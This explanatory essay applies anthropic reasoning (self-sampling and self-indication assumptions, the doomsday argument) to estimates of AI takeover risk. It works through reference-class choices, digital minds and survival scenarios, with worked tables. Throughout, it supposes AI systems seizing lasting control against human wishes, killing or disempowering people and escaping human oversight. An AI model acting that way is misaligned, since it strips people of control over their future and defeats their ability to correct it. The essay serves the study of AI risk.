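# Observer counting and the probability of AI takeover across universes

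## How counting observers enters an estimate of takeover risk

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not everyone dies. Most people who estimate its probability reason from the technology, the companies that build it and the governments that might restrain them. Since the early 1980s, a few physicists and philosophers have argued that predictions about the human future should also take into account that the person making the prediction exists, and does so at a particular point in history. They call this anthropic reasoning. For takeover, the question is whether our being here now, before any takeover, should raise the estimate, lower it or leave it unchanged.

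### What the public numbers measure

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put his own figure at ">10% within the next decade". (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue.) His post, which appears in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), backed up a warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the company. Hubinger was thinking of future systems that improve themselves. He called the risk from existing models "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*

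Other well-known figures are in the same range. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% for human extinction, Elon Musk's "as high as 20%" and the 25% that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives to things going "really, really badly". Surveys that ask a narrower question produce lower numbers. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The median expert put the probability at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and at 0.08%, 1% and 2% by the same dates if it is slow. *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), by the economist Tim Harford, reports on a project that uses AI systems as forecasters. Their forecasts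 for AI killing roughly a billion people were below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because they measure the probability of different events, none of which is quite a takeover. Terrorists could kill a tenth of humanity with an AI-designed pathogen while people stayed in control of AI. AIs could also seize control and leave most people alive. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, distinguished between these outcomes. He expects that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they will "permanently lose control of it", and he said most people could die in that case.

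Harford asks what a sensible estimate would look like. It would at least name its event and its deadline. Even if everyone agreed on both, a figure of 10% could mean any of three things. It could be a credence, which is how confident someone is, on a scale from 0 to 1, that our own world will see a takeover. It could be a frequency, which is the share of civilizations that see one. Or it could be a share of measure, where a measure is the rule that sets how much weight each universe gets when someone compares them, or how much each branch gets if history divides into branches, as it does in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

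The three can differ a good deal. If 300 of a thousand civilizations that build advanced AI lose control of it, the frequency of takeover is 30%. If each of those 300 is in a branch of weight 1 and each of the other 700 is in a branch of weight 3, the share of measure with a takeover is 300 out of 2,400, or 12.5%. Someone who knows all this, but not which of the thousand civilizations she lives in, might put the probability of takeover in hers at 30% or 12.5%, depending on whether she thinks weight should matter. If she also knows that her civilization is building its AI in an unusual hurry, she should probably give a higher probability than either.

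Hubinger's figure is a credence about our own world. It does not commit him to thinking that a tenth of all civilizations fall to their AIs: if his doubt is mostly about a fact that is the same everywhere, such as how hard alignment is, then perhaps nearly all of them do or nearly none. Nor can anyone pass from a frequency to a credence without some premise about how our civilization relates to the rest. Anthropic reasoning tries to supply that premise. (With infinitely many universes even the frequency has no definite value until somebody has picked a measure.)

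### Selection effects and two rules for handling them

*Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom 2002) begins with ordinary cases of biased evidence. In one, a young investor has read that stocks have done much better than bonds over long periods. Most of the good data come from the American and British exchanges, which have traded without interruption for over a century. But wars, revolutions and currency collapses wiped out whole exchanges elsewhere, which is why those places have no continuous records. An investor who looks only at the exchanges that survived will tend to overestimate what stocks earn.

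An observation selection effect is a bias of the same sort, except that the filter is the need for an observer to exist. For example, intelligent life arose on Earth, but all observers would find that it arose on their own planet, whether such life is common or rare. This observation therefore doesn't show that intelligent life arises easily on planets like ours. It only counts against the possibility that such life is so improbable that it would probably have arisen nowhere.

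A person who wonders in 2026 about a future takeover is in a similar situation. She would see a world without a takeover today whether or not one happens in 2035, so this observation does not by itself help her distinguish the two futures. She might distinguish them by how many other people each contains and how surprising it would be to find herself among the early ones. To do that, she needs a rule for treating her own position as evidence.

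Under Bostrom's rule, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), a person should reason as if she were randomly drawn from the observers who actually exist in her reference class. An observer here is any being that could ask which world it is in and where it is in that world. The reference class is the set of observers she treats herself as a random member of. In the simplest example, a hundred prisoners are held in separate cells, ninety painted blue on the outside and ten painted red. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident that his cell is blue.

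Bostrom also has a scientific reason for wanting some such rule. In a large enough universe, every possible observation is made somewhere, even if only by a deluded mind formed by random thermal motion. Someone would therefore measure the cosmic background radiation at 2.7 kelvin even if the true figure were 3.1. The measurement supports 2.7 only because a far larger fraction of observers would get that reading if 2.7 were right.

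The rival rule is the self-indication assumption, or SIA. Whoever follows it gives each hypothesis extra weight in proportion to how many observers in her situation the hypothesis contains. The two rules are easiest to compare as formulas. Let P(h) be the prior, the credence in hypothesis h before taking the evidence of one's own position into account. Let n be the number of observers who, if h is true, have exactly one's own evidence, and let N be the size of the reference class if h is true. The posterior, the credence afterwards, is then

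SSA: posterior of h ∝ P(h) × n/N

SIA: posterior of h ∝ P(h) × n

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each hypothesis's credence is its product divided by the sum of the products for all hypotheses, which makes the credences add up to 1. Bostrom uses the name SIA for something slightly different, a separate factor of N that can be applied on top of SSA. The arithmetic is the same, since N × n/N = n, and later writers mostly use the name for the combined weighting.

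The rules give different answers in Incubator, one of Bostrom's thought experiments. A machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On tails it creates one man, who has a black beard. On heads it creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. The rooms are dark at first. Then the lights come on, and a man sees that his beard is black. How confident should he be that the coin fell tails, before and after the lights come on?

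| What he knows | n (tails, heads) | N (tails, heads) | Tails under SSA | Tails under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still dark | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Light on, black beard | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Each rule gives heads a credence of one half in one row and a different credence in the other. Bostrom points out that it is incoherent to stay at one half throughout, as many people are first inclined to do because the coin is fair. A white beard would have proved heads, and if one possible finding would raise the credence in heads, the other must lower it. A man who starts at one half in the dark therefore cannot stay there once he has seen a black beard. SSA and SIA disagree about whether his credence should differ from one half before or after he sees the beard.

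### Two histories

This example compares two possible histories, one with an AI takeover and one without, and gives them even prior odds. About 10¹¹ people have been born so far, by a generous count; the astronomer Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, estimates that a person alive today is about the sixty billionth to be born. In the takeover history, AIs take control soon and human births stop, so the total stays near 10¹¹. In the other, humanity goes on for a very long time and 10¹⁴ people live in all. Bostrom's comparison of 200 billion people with 200 trillion has the same thousandfold ratio.

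Starting from even odds just keeps the arithmetic readable. Both rules multiply the odds by a factor, so anyone who prefers to start from Hubinger's 10% can replace 1 to 1 with 1 to 9 and use the same factor. A factor of 1 would leave the estimate at 10%. A factor of 10 towards takeover would give odds of 10 to 9, or about 53%. Observer counting therefore enters the estimate after someone has studied the technology and arrived at odds, which the count then multiplies by a factor that may be 1.

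Under SIA the factor here is 1. The number n counts only people with exactly the evidence of someone alive in 2026, and both histories contain the same number of them because they are identical up to 2026. The enormous later population of the long history is not counted, because those people would know from the date that they live later. The factor therefore leaves the prior probability unchanged, whether it is 50% or 10%.

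Bostrom's two-step version gives the same result. The first step weights each history by its population, which favors the long history by a factor of a thousand, since it holds 10¹⁴ people against 10¹¹. The second step accounts for the discovery that one is a particular early person, which has a chance of 1 in 10¹⁴ in the long history and 1 in 10¹¹ in the short one. Multiplying the population by this chance gives 1 for both histories, so the two steps cancel. Ćirković, who rejects SIA, agrees that the cancellation is exact.

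Under SIA, the odds of takeover stay the same only if both hypotheses imply the same number of people in our position. Suppose that no takeover implied three planets with people in precisely our position, and takeover implied one. Starting from even odds, SIA would then give odds of 3 to 1 against takeover, even though nobody had learned anything about AI. So someone who accepts SIA can ignore how many people live later, with or without a takeover, but must account for anything that links the chance of takeover to the number of people now in our position.

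Under SSA the result depends on N, and therefore on the choice of reference class. If the class is everyone ever born, n/N is a thousand times larger in the takeover history, so the odds shift towards takeover by a factor of a thousand. This is the doomsday argument applied to AI takeover.

### The main objection to each rule

Bostrom argues against SIA with a thought experiment called the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates. The first implies that the universe holds a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies that it holds a trillion trillion trillion. The evidence favours neither, and the physicists are about to run an experiment that will settle the matter. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because the second theory implies a trillion times as many observers and so, by SIA, is about a trillion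 times more likely. Almost everybody finds this absurd, and Bostrom takes it, together with some related cases, as reason to reject SIA. In Incubator, if heads produced a million people and had a prior of only one in a thousand, a man in the dark who followed SIA would still be 99.9% sure of heads, though he could see no evidence against tails.

Bostrom thinks one's own existence is mostly uninformative. SIA would be right, he says, if a messenger had picked someone at random from all *possible* observers, checked whether that person existed, and reported that they did. But nobody can learn that she herself doesn't exist. *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* argues instead that existing is evidence like any other, and is more likely where there are more ways to exist. The essay adds, crediting the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, that many of SIA's strangest results follow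 directly from arguments that are very hard to fault.

SSA is also presumptuous, which I think weakens the objection without refuting it.

Suppose both theories put Earth at the recognisable centre of the cosmos and differ only in how many observers live further out. None of those observers could be us, so n is the same on both theories and SIA doesn't favour either. SSA, with all observers in the reference class, now favours the theory with the smaller population by a trillion to one. Each rule therefore produces extreme confidence in some version of the story.

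A more modest answer is that nobody should be certain of a rule this contested. Someone who gives SIA a credence of 0.9, and would put even odds on the two theories if SIA is wrong, ends up about 95% confident in the more populous theory, which still leaves plenty of reason to run the experiment. SIA does not lead to presumptuous confidence in the two histories above. The objection matters for takeover risk only where a hypothesis about takeover comes with a hypothesis about how many civilizations like ours there are.

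The main complaint about SSA is that nobody can say what the reference class is. Bostrom illustrates the problem with a variant of Incubator. A man wakes in Room 1 whichever way a coin lands, and if it lands heads, a machine also puts something in Room 2. Under SSA, once the man knows he is in Room 1, his credence in heads should be 1/3 if the machine would add another man, but 1/2 if it would add a rock, since a rock is not an observer. If it would add a million gifted chimpanzees, his credence should be about one in a million if chimpanzees are in the reference class and 1/2 if they are not, and no fact about the coin, the rooms or the man seems to settle whether they are.

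Restricting the class to people with exactly one's own evidence means ignoring ordinary evidence. Suppose the machine makes ten people whether the coin lands heads or tails, and gives all ten red jackets on tails but only one of them a red jacket on heads. Someone in a red jacket should favour tails by ten to one. But with the smallest possible class, n/N is 1 in both cases, so she learns nothing from her jacket.

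Bostrom accepts that the choice of reference class may be partly subjective, much as a prior is, but replies that many conclusions hold for every reasonable class. That seems right for the temperature of the background radiation. It is much less reassuring for takeover, because he leaves open whether the class includes superintelligent computers, as well as chimpanzees and Neanderthals, and a takeover would be likely to add such computers.

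## Who counts as an observer after a takeover

According to Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, the physicist Brandon Carter was the first to think of treating our living early in history as evidence of a short future, but he did not publish the idea, and the philosopher John Leslie set it out clearly in print in 1989. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott found it independently and published his own version in 1993. All three were concerned with human extinction. Unlike an asteroid impact, an AI takeover may leave behind a great many minds, which may also be observers.

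### From birth rank to a short future

Bostrom explains the reasoning with two urns. One holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. A man picks an urn by tossing a coin, draws a ball at random and sees number 7. The chance of drawing number 7 was one in ten with the small urn and one in a million with the large one, so he should now be 99.999% confident that he has the small urn.

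In the doomsday argument, a person's birth rank (her place in the order of all human births) corresponds to the number on the ball. If N humans ever live, then under SSA her chance of having any particular rank up to N is 1/N. Bostrom's example starts with a credence of 5% that 200 billion humans will ever live and 95% that 200 trillion will. A rank of about 60 billion is a thousand times more probable if the total is 200 billion, so learning that one has this rank raises the credence in the smaller total from 5% to about 98%.

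Gott used no prior and assumed only that we observe humanity at a random point in its course, measured in births. With 60 billion births behind us, this gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion future births. Gott had used the same method on Stonehenge, and Bostrom objects that a terrorist who plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight would be foolish to predict its future from its age. Similarly, we know a good deal about our own prospects. Leslie includes that knowledge in the prior, so someone who starts out very hopeful may still be fairly hopeful after applying the argument.

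One weakness of the urn comparison is that the man can report what he expected before he looked at the ball, whereas nobody has ever known the state of the world without also knowing roughly how many people came before them. Bostrom tries to describe a person who lacks only this information by imagining that she learns of a million alien species, so that she can't tell her rank among all observers. But she would still know her rank among humans, and could refuse to treat that as random. He concludes that nobody has refuted the argument, that people who don't find it persuasive may go on rejecting it, and that the argument probably fails in the end.

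### Three counts of the same two histories

The two histories from the previous section had even prior odds, with 10¹¹ humans in all if AIs take over soon and 10¹⁴ people if they don't. The statistician Radford Neal uses the same totals in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) and calculates that SSA lowers the probability of the long future from one half to 0.000999. If the short future is a takeover, the probability of a takeover is then 99.9%.

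That figure assumes that only humans count. If AIs count too, and a takeover would produce as many observers as a future under human control, our early position is equally likely in both, and the probability of takeover stays at 50%. If the AIs that take over instead produce 10¹⁷ minds, against 10¹⁴ without a takeover, our early position would be a thousand times less likely in the takeover history, and the probability of takeover falls to 0.1%.

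| Who is in the reference class | N with takeover | N without | Takeover under SSA | Takeover under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only; takeover ends human births | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁴ | 99.9% | 50% |
| Humans and AIs; equally many either way | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 50% | 50% |
| Humans and AIs; more after a takeover | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁴ | 0.1% | 50% |

Someone who starts from Hubinger's 10% would end up at 99.1%, 10% or 0.01%, depending on the row. The first and last rows can describe the same future, in which AIs wipe out humanity and fill the galaxy with their successors. A person becomes nearly certain that this will happen if she leaves those successors out of her reference class, and nearly certain that it won't if she includes them.

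Leslie wrote that "perhaps nothing too much hangs on" the choice of class, because the next few centuries would be heavily populated if nothing went wrong, and machines were unlikely to think in a human way within that time. Bostrom replied in 2002 that many people who had thought seriously about such machines expected them before 2050. Leslie also proposed choosing the class to suit the question. Someone who wants to know how many red balls are in an urn can decide where red ends and orange begins. Likewise, someone interested in the future of two-armed humans can count only those.

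This doesn't work when the groups may have different futures. Bostrom imagines a person with haemophilia who hears that gene therapy might remove the condition from the population long before humanity dies out. If he counts only haemophiliacs, his early position among them gives him a reason to expect the therapy to succeed, which is absurd. Similarly, after a takeover, human births may stop while the number of AIs grows. Neal adds that our descendants might put computers in their brains before they settle the galaxy. He finds it ridiculous that whether we would call them human should affect how likely we think they are to settle it.

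Other choices of class change what the argument predicts. Bostrom notes that if descendants of that kind belong to a class of their own, then at most we should expect the change to come before vastly more humans have lived. If 2 × 10¹¹ humans live before everyone changes, the first row's factor of 1,000 becomes a factor of 2, and the probability of takeover is 67%. *Odds for an enlightened rather than barren future* (2016) considers a class of people who think about humanity's long-term fate. The argument then predicts only that few people will think about it in future, which might be because everyone is dead or because people have lost interest.

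Under SIA, the result doesn't depend on the class, because N cancels and leaves only n. In the last row, SIA first favours takeover by 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁴, and learning that one is a particular early human then exactly cancels this advantage. Neal proves that N cancels for any class that includes everyone who could have one's evidence. A person who accepts SIA therefore doesn't have to decide whether AIs, chimpanzees or people with implants belong in the class.

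### Surviving humans and digital minds

The first row also assumes that a takeover ends human births. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed that a takeover would kill about half of the people then alive in expectation and have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. He attributes most of that 25% to AIs that expand industry very fast, which might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for material. The rest comes from AIs that kill people to win or keep power, and from a few that want to kill people for its own sake.

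Greenblatt expects some people to survive because keeping them alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would care at least slightly about keeping people alive, either because of something in their training or because others, such as aliens, would offer them something in return. Slight care might not be enough, so he puts the chance that they would care enough to keep people alive at about 70%. A reader who replied to the post put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10–15%.

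The doomsday calculation depends on how many people are born after a takeover, and hardly at all on how many die in it, because the victims have already been born and count towards N either way. If the AIs kept ten million people in a reserve and each lived for a century, there would be 100,000 births a year, or 10¹⁴ in a billion years. N would then be about the same with and without a takeover, and SSA would leave the probability at 50% even if only humans counted as observers.

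But this holds only if such a reserve is certain. If a takeover instead leads to extinction with Greenblatt's probability of 25%, and otherwise to a reserve with 10¹⁴ births, the extinction branch supplies nearly all of the probability of our birth rank given takeover. SSA still favours takeover by a factor of about 250, which raises its probability from 50% to 99.6%. It also raises the probability of extinction given takeover from 25% to 99.7%. So the possibility that humans would be kept alive does little to weaken the doomsday argument for someone who accepts it.

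Digital minds could affect the count long before any takeover. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), Derek Shiller, a philosopher at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, defines a digital mind as an AI system that shows enough of five traits: stable goals, a coherent personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn and grow, and general intelligence. He bases his forecast on the uses people may find for digital minds. His median is about 5 million of them in 2030 and 250 million in 2035, and the upper end of his 95% range for 2035 is 20 billion.

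These systems may or may not be observers, since Shiller deliberately goes by outward traits and leaves open whether they have experiences. Caviola and Saad's *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, uses a stricter definition that includes only minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare.

It is also not obvious how to tell one digital mind from another. In Shiller's example, one model on one cluster of chips acts as a different virtual friend to each of a hundred people. Shiller counts from the users' side and gets a hundred, whereas counting models would give one. If a virtual friend lasts only for a single conversation, the number over a year could be thousands of times larger.

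These minds would exist in both histories, so they make the two totals more alike. Suppose that 10¹² of them exist before any takeover could happen, and that all of them count. The totals are then about 1.1 × 10¹² with a takeover and 1.01 × 10¹⁴ without, and the factor in favour of takeover drops from 1,000 to about 92. The probability of takeover is still 98.9%, but it would be lower if there were 10¹⁴ such minds. Under SSA, a person's estimate of takeover risk therefore depends on whether a hundred chatbots running on one model count as one observer or a hundred.

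### Counting by size of mind

In *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, Toby Pereira (2017) uses the third row's reasoning to argue that superintelligence is unlikely ever to exist. He first notes that if the reference class includes all conscious beings, humans are a tiny minority of it, and each of us should be astonished to be human. To solve this puzzle, he proposes weighting observers by the size of their minds, so that one person might count as much as a very large number of mice. Similarly, water is more typical of the Earth's surface than land, even though there are more countries than oceans.

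The proposal extends Bostrom's earlier change to SSA, which was to sample moments of observation instead of whole observers. That change alone affects the doomsday argument. *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption* (2012) points out that most of the roughly 100 billion people of the past died young, so together they lived only one or two trillion years. Eight billion people would match that total in 125 to 250 years. Sampling moments instead of people therefore puts a much larger share of history in the present, which makes our position more surprising if the future is long.

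Pereira considers AI that exceeds the cleverest human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. His argument has three premises. If anyone builds one such AI, there will be many. If there are many and they are conscious, they will account for most of the conscious experience that ever occurs. And since we should expect our own minds to be fairly typical, such AIs probably don't account for most of it. He concludes that we will probably not create such AI. The factor against takeover in the table's third row would grow from a thousand to a million if each of 10¹⁷ AI minds counted as much as a thousand humans.

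Pereira uses an example of Leslie's to argue that AIs that don't exist yet can affect what we should expect. Three people receive an emerald in one century, and five thousand others receive one several centuries later. Someone who has an emerald but doesn't know which century it is should bet on the later one, even though the five thousand wouldn't be alive yet if she were in the earlier one. If everyone bet on the earlier century, five thousand people would lose and three would win.

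However, both groups in the emerald case certainly exist at some time, whereas with superintelligence we don't know whether the later group will ever exist. Leslie himself thought the doomsday argument much weaker if the future is not yet determined, though Bostrom disagrees.

Pereira also considers ways his premises could be false. There might be only a few superintelligent systems, or much of their computing power might go into simulating creatures like us. Computers also might not be conscious, as the philosopher John Searle has argued, though Pereira rejects that argument. He admits that he has found no particular obstacle to superintelligence and that the chance of human-level AI may still be over 50%.

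Pereira's argument counts equally against takeover and against a future in which superintelligent AIs serve human wishes, since the AIs' minds would be just as large in that future and perhaps just as numerous. Suppose that we are sure to have superintelligence, and that it produces 10¹⁷ minds whether or not it obeys us. Then we are in the second row, and the probability of takeover does not change. The argument lowers that probability only if it makes superintelligence less likely, or if AIs that escape control would produce more or larger minds than AIs that don't.

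### Whether the AIs would be conscious

Some people accept that AIs will fill the future but conclude instead that the AIs will not be conscious. If AIs wipe out the 10¹¹ humans and then multiply to 10¹⁷, they will count as observers only if they are conscious. Under SSA, being human is therefore a million times more probable if the AIs are not conscious than if they are. Someone who started with even odds on the two hypotheses would become practically certain, without examining any AIs, that AIs have no experiences.

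SIA does not support this inference. Both hypotheses contain the same humans with the same evidence, so n is equal and the odds stay even. The case for SIA is easy to see over many trials in which a fair coin decides whether the AIs will be conscious. About half of all the humans would live before conscious AIs, and that half would be wrong if everyone followed the SSA argument.

A defender of SSA can answer that hardly any *observers* would be wrong, because the conscious AIs outnumber the humans and know that they are conscious. She can add that if all these trials really took place, everyone in them would belong to one large class, and SSA would give the humans even odds too. The two rules disagree only if there is a single trial, which may well be the actual case, since whether computers can be conscious is presumably the same everywhere.

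The inference undermines the table's third row, which assumed that AIs after a takeover are certain to be observers. If there is instead an even chance that they are, while the 10¹⁴ people in the history without a takeover certainly are, the prior is 50% for no takeover, 25% for a takeover by conscious AIs and 25% for a takeover by unconscious ones. Under SSA, the small number of observers in the last case raises the probability of takeover to 99.8%. Even if the chance that the AIs are unconscious were only 1%, the probability of takeover would be 91%.

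So a person who accepts SSA can be reassured by the third row only if she thinks the chance that the AIs are unconscious is below about one in a thousand. She would need a settled theory of consciousness to be that confident. She could avoid the calculation by including AIs in her reference class whether or not they are conscious, but then she would need another reason for including them.

### Starting from influence instead of birth rank

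In *Doomsday rings twice*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2019) gives a doomsday argument that he thinks survives SIA. He writes that we seem to live at a time when people can destroy humanity or secure its future, which would place us among the most important people who will ever live. A person is important in his sense if some action open to her would, in expectation, greatly change the value of human history for better or worse, even if she fails or never tries.

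He assumes that ten billion people live during this dangerous period, and that nobody before or after has as much influence. If humanity dies out soon, after a total of 100 billion people, we are in the most important 10%. If it survives and the total reaches 100 trillion, we are in the most important 0.01%. By the same arithmetic as for birth rank, SSA makes our importance a thousand times more probable if humanity dies out soon, which raises a 5% credence in early extinction to 98.1%.

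Mogensen accepts that SIA defeats the original argument. He reasons that a person knows she is "here now", at a place and time with exactly one occupant on either hypothesis. Under SSA, this fact alone favours the smaller population by exactly as much as SIA favours the larger one, so the two effects cancel. The same fact implies that she was born before anyone who exists only if humanity survives, so her birth rank gives her no further evidence.

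Mogensen argues that her importance is different because she can't infer it just from the fact that she is here now. It is new evidence for extinction, and SIA can't cancel it, because using SIA a second time would be double counting. He adds that if she had somehow learned of her importance first, SIA would have cancelled that evidence, and learning her location would then have produced the shift toward extinction.

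This last step is hard to reconcile with the formulas for SSA and SIA. The person at this location is important on either hypothesis, so exactly one observer in N has both the location and the importance, and the joint probability is 1/N. SIA's factor of N cancels that 1/N. If location and importance were independent, the joint probability would be 1/N times 10¹⁰/N, and a single factor of N would leave a shift towards extinction. Mogensen is right that knowing one's location as "here now" differs from knowing it as "Earth in a dangerous century", but once a person knows both, n is the same for the two hypotheses, and SIA doesn't change her estimate.

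Under SSA the argument still has force, and Mogensen considers how to avoid its conclusion. Supposing that the danger never ends doesn't help much. He puts the chance of extinction this century at about 15%, and at that rate humanity would have less than an even chance of lasting 450 years. He leans instead towards the view that we have almost no influence after all, perhaps because the effects of our actions vanish in institutions too large and complicated for us to steer. He is unsure what this would mean for people who work to reduce the risk.

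The choice of reference class matters here too. AIs about to take over would have at least as much influence on the future as any human does now. If they count as observers and are numerous, our position may not be unusual.

### Conditioning on everything one knows

Neal thinks that both SSA and SIA are unnecessary. In his method, full non-indexical conditioning, a person updates on everything she knows, including all her memories, but only as the fact that *somebody* with exactly these memories exists. She leaves out the indexical information that she is this person.

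He illustrates this with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, who don't know how many there are. Each sits alone in a room and tosses a coin three times, and one subject gets heads, tails, tails. If she conditions only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, she gets an odd weighting, because with 20 subjects someone almost certainly would. But she also knows that the subject has her hair colour, her school and her opinion of rice pudding. The chance that a given subject matches all of this is a tiny number ε, so with 20 subjects the chance that one of them does is about 20ε. She should therefore favour 20 subjects over one by 20 to 1, as she would under SIA.

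The chance that someone exists with the memories of a particular reader in 2026, including what she knows about her place in history, is the same tiny number whether or not AIs take over in 2035. So the probability of takeover stays at 50%, and the calculation doesn't require a reference class. The method fails if the universe is so large that it probably contains exact duplicates of her, because somebody with her memories would then exist on nearly any hypothesis.

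Neal also has a test for SSA that bears on whether AIs belong in the reference class. Two reasoners who share all their information should agree. Suppose a human and an AI start with even odds on two theories. Theory A has 100 humans and 100 AIs, and theory B has 100 humans and 1,000 AIs. On both theories, each human has one AI companion. The human counts only humans, who all have companions on either theory, so the human's odds stay even. The AI counts only AIs, who all have companions on theory A but only one in ten of whom do on theory B, so it favours A by ten to one.

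If both count humans and AIs, both favour A by 5.5 to 1. Under SIA they agree on even odds whichever class they use. So a person who follows SSA and expects to agree with a well-informed AI has to include that AI in her class. This is a reason to reject the first row of the table, at least for AIs that are observers by anyone's standard. But, as Neal says, she would then have to know in advance all the observers she ought to agree with.

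In October 2026 Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, three researchers in statistics and astronomy, defended the opposite choice, keeping the indexical information. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) develops what they call full indexical conditioning, an alternative that Neal had briefly mentioned. Their reasoner, Alice, updates on two facts: that someone with exactly her memories exists, and that she is the one "selected" from the reference class. The first has the probability that Neal uses, and the second multiplies it by 1/N, where N is the number of observers in the class. Nobody has to have literally selected her. In their example, a professor writes a program to analyse the memories of whoever uses it, and can't predict which of the N observers that will be.

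For the doomsday argument, suppose that Alice is the k-th human. The chance that she exists is ε if N is at least k, and zero otherwise. Multiplied by 1/N, this gives

probability of Alice's evidence = ε/N for N ≥ k.

This is the result of SSA, and in the two histories it again gives 99.9% for takeover if the class is humanity. Brewer and colleagues describe the factor 1/N as relatively modest and say that strong prior knowledge can easily outweigh it. That is fair when the plausible values of N are close together. But the factor is a thousand times smaller for an N of 10¹⁴ than for an N of 10¹¹, and few people have prior knowledge about takeover strong enough to outweigh that difference.

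Neal objects that such reasoning would lead the last person alive to doubt what she had learned about how many people lived before her. Brewer and colleagues accept that she would have some evidence for a small past population, but they argue that in practice her historical knowledge would far outweigh it. They add that any statistical method misleads the few people who see unusual data.

Their boldest claim is that the choice of reference class makes no difference to substantive conclusions, as long as the class is large enough for the question. In their first example, Alice is Welsh and wants to know how the population of Wales compares with that of the United States. If her reference class is the people of these two countries, the fact that she is Welsh favours a large Welsh share of the class. If her class is instead the people of the UK and North America, only the way of writing the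 evidence changes. The Welsh share of this larger class is the UK's share of it multiplied by the Welsh share of the UK, and her evidence favours large values of both.

They treat the doomsday argument the same way. The smaller class is our species, *Homo sapiens*, and the larger is the genus *Homo*, which includes extinct relatives such as the Neanderthals. The results for the two classes differ by a factor of f, the share of the genus that belongs to our species. They say this factor is an irrelevant constant for someone who wants to know the size of the genus.

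Here the smaller class contains only humans, and the larger one contains both humans and AIs. The human share of all observers, f, depends on whether there is a takeover. The numbers below come from the third row, where 10¹¹ humans and then 10¹⁷ AIs exist if there is a takeover, and 10¹⁴ humans exist if there isn't.

| Factor | With takeover | Without | Odds for takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of humans: 1/N | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 1,000 to 1 |
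| Human share of observers: f | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| Humans and AIs: f × 1/N | 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 to 1,000 |

The multiplication is correct, but the conclusions are still opposite. The factor f drops out only if a person's beliefs about the human share are independent of her beliefs about the human total. That may be a fair assumption about Neanderthals, but a takeover would change both the share and the total. Brewer and colleagues give the correction for dependent quantities in an appendix. Alice can use it to calculate once she has chosen the larger class, but it gives her no reason to choose that class.

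Their rule is that the class must be at least as large as the group the question is about, and a Welsh reasoner who counted only herself would indeed go wrong. They could therefore reject the first row, because a class of only humans is too small for a question about AIs. But the rule sets no upper limit, and they write that one could widen the class to all mammals or all animals. If Alice adds 10²⁰ insects that live in both histories, the observers whose number depends on takeover become a negligible part of the total, and all three rows come within a tenth of a percentage point of 50%. In the third row, the probability of takeover is 0.1% if the class contains humans and AIs and almost exactly 50% if it also includes insects, and the rule allows both classes.

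## Risk that is the same in every universe and risk that varies between them

The calculations so far compare two possible histories of one civilization. But the universe may be large enough to hold many civilizations that build AI, and our own history may divide into many branches. AIs might then take over in some civilizations or branches and not in others. In that case, how much a person can learn from living early in history depends on what she is unsure about.

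The LessWrong discussion *what to read on the informal multi world model* gives the example of a ten-minute calculation whose correct answer is 63. If the programmer made a mistake, the computer may return 62, and it will then do so in practically every branch that descends from the moment the calculation began. A person who is 50% confident in the program should therefore expect nearly all of the branches to get 63 or nearly none of them, rather than half. If the program instead printed 62 or 63 according to a quantum random number generator, half of the branches would get each answer.

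Doubt about the programmer's mistake is shared uncertainty, which concerns a fact that is the same in every universe or branch. Doubt about the random number is local uncertainty, which concerns a fact that varies between them. Many real doubts combine the two. For example, if a mint may be making all its coins lopsided, uncertainty about how each coin lands is local, but uncertainty about how often the coins land heads is shared.

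### Shared and local reasons for survival

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) classifies the ways humanity might survive AI. It starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if at least one premise is false, and each could fail in two main ways. The first fails if scientific barriers stop AI from becoming that powerful (a technical plateau) or if humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). The second fails if powerful AIs have goals that give them no reason to destroy us (alignment) or if people can reliably detect and disable any that do have such a reason (oversight).

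Survival in this sense is easier than avoiding a takeover. If AIs ran the world's governments but otherwise let people flourish, Cappelen and colleagues would say that humanity had survived. An estimate of takeover risk has to count that case as a takeover.

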